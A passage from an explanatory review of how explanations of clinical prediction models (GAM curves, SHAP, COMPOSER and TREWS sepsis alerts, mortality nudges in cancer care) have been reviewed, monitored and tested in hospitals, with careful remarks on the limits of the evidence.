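Hegselmann and colleagues tested how well people can read such a model. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 of its curves in four hours, about three minutes per curve. They had agreed beforehand on four reasons for removing a curve: it reproduced inequalities in care, reflected a quirk in the data, contradicted medical knowledge, or couldn't be interpreted.

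The physicians found problems with 33 curves and removed 18. The most common problem, affecting 17 curves, was that nobody could work out what they meant. Some showed unfamiliar quantities, such as how much a patient's carbon dioxide level had varied over a day. All five terms that combined two features failed for this reason. The physicians could see what these terms did but not what they meant for a patient.

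After the removals, the AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. A version with only the 80 single-feature curves had already reached 0.681, so the improvement seems to have come from dropping the five combined terms, not from acting on the physicians' other objections. On a second measure, which reflects how well a model finds the few patients who return, the reviewed model scored slightly lower than the single-feature version (0.119 compared with 0.130).

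The team also noticed that they were inventing explanations for curves without clear evidence. They tended to trust the model more when a curve was hard to understand. Most curves looked at least slightly wrong, so it was unclear which ones to remove, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another panel would choose differently. A transparent model shows how it uses each feature, but clinicians still have to decide whether that use is acceptable.

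### Watching a model after launch

A feature can pass review and still fail later. Lundberg and colleagues looked for such failures by using SHAP to explain a model's error instead of its prediction. A feature gets a negative SHAP value when it reduces the error and a positive one when it increases the error. If a feature's SHAP value rises over time, something about the feature has probably changed.

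Researchers tracked the error credited to each feature in a model that predicted how long medical procedures would take, using data on 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and treated the next three years as if it were in use. Partway through those three years, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The overall error showed nothing unusual, but the error credited to one of the rooms jumped at the swap.

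The method also uncovered a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed. The researchers found it by investigating why the error attributed to general anaesthesia rose sharply early in the simulated period and then fell back. A third feature, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gradually went from improving the predictions to worsening them, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one heart procedure took.

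This was a retrospective simulation, so the researchers found the records fault after it was over, and no hospital was using the model to schedule operations. The method would also be harder to use with mortality models, because the length of an operation is known the same day, while the error of a one-year mortality model takes a year to appear. It also would not flag asthma in the pneumonia example, because asthma makes the predictions more accurate as long as the hospital keeps treating patients with asthma intensively.

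*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the simpler checks that COMPOSER's developers use. A dashboard tracks whether the typical value of each feature stays within set limits. Every two weeks, the team also checks how many cases the tool catches and how many of its alerts are correct. If either falls too low, a plan made in advance requires retraining. That hadn't happened by the time of the report.

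### What explanations have changed in hospitals

Explanations might change a model, what clinicians do, or what happens to patients, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

There is some evidence that these reviews change models. The COPD and German teams both found faults by looking at how their models used features. Wang and colleagues reported a plan for a large hospital to adapt their edited sepsis model for use, but not whether it happened. COMPOSER's developers also adjusted their algorithm before launch, in response to physicians who reviewed its alerts in real time while nurses couldn't yet see them. Those physicians were judging whether the alerts were accurate and useful, rather than reviewing features on a plot.

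COMPOSER is also the best example of a live tool that shows the reasons for its alerts. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk, an alert appears with the features that contributed most. The nurse can respond that no infection is suspected, that treatment is under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last option in over half of their responses, and they closed only about 6% of alerts without responding.

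Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They used the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER:

| | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Patients with sepsis who died in hospital | 11.4% | 9.5% |

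The second row would mean about 22 lives saved. But nobody randomised the patients, and the fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Nurses also received training and regular feedback as part of the launch. Even if COMPOSER caused the whole improvement, the study can't show that listing reasons helped, because every alert listed them.

TREWS, a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins, raises the same difficulty. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a research review, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. This compares faster and slower responses to the same tool, so it doesn't show whether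 anything clinicians read alongside the alert made a difference. Mortality may also have been lower because clinicians respond faster to patients who are easier to diagnose and treat.

### Changing care without giving reasons

Studies of cancer care suggest that a mortality model can change what clinicians do even when they aren't shown the reasons for its predictions. Parikh and colleagues gave 15 clinicians weekly printed lists of patients whose predicted risk of dying within six months was at least 30%. The clinicians assessed 171 of these patients and considered 100 suitable for a conversation about their goals and wishes. The paper doesn't describe the lists as including reasons for the predictions. The 100 patients had almost the same average predicted risk as the others (67% and 64%), so the clinicians were using knowledge that the predicted risk didn't capture.

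Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, then ran a randomised trial in which groups of clinicians started to receive the predictions at different times. The predictions came with nudges, prompts designed to make a conversation more likely. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports the later results for 20,506 patients. Conversations took place at 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients, up from 3.4%. The share of patients who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

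The trial tested predictions and nudges together, and its summary doesn't mention explanations of individual predictions, so it's good evidence that the combination changed care but doesn't show whether SHAP helps. Prompts don't always have such a large effect. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, nudging both clinicians and patients was only marginally better than an active control.

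In their 2026 review of anaesthesiology, Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial that had compared a prediction with an explanation to the same prediction without one on outcomes around the time of surgery. They also found none that had shown explanations to improve patients' outcomes. They searched the literature up to March 2026, though not exhaustively. They observe that anaesthetists already rely on devices whose workings they can't inspect, such as brain monitors, when there is enough evidence that the devices help.

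A hospital with a tool like COMPOSER could run the comparison by leaving the reasons out of the alerts for a random half of its patients. If the reasons accounted for the entire fall in deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, the trial would need about 4,100 patients with sepsis in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The two San Diego departments would take nearly three years to see enough patients for both groups. Detecting a rise in recommended care from 48.4% to 53.4% would take about 1,600 patients per group, or a little over a year.
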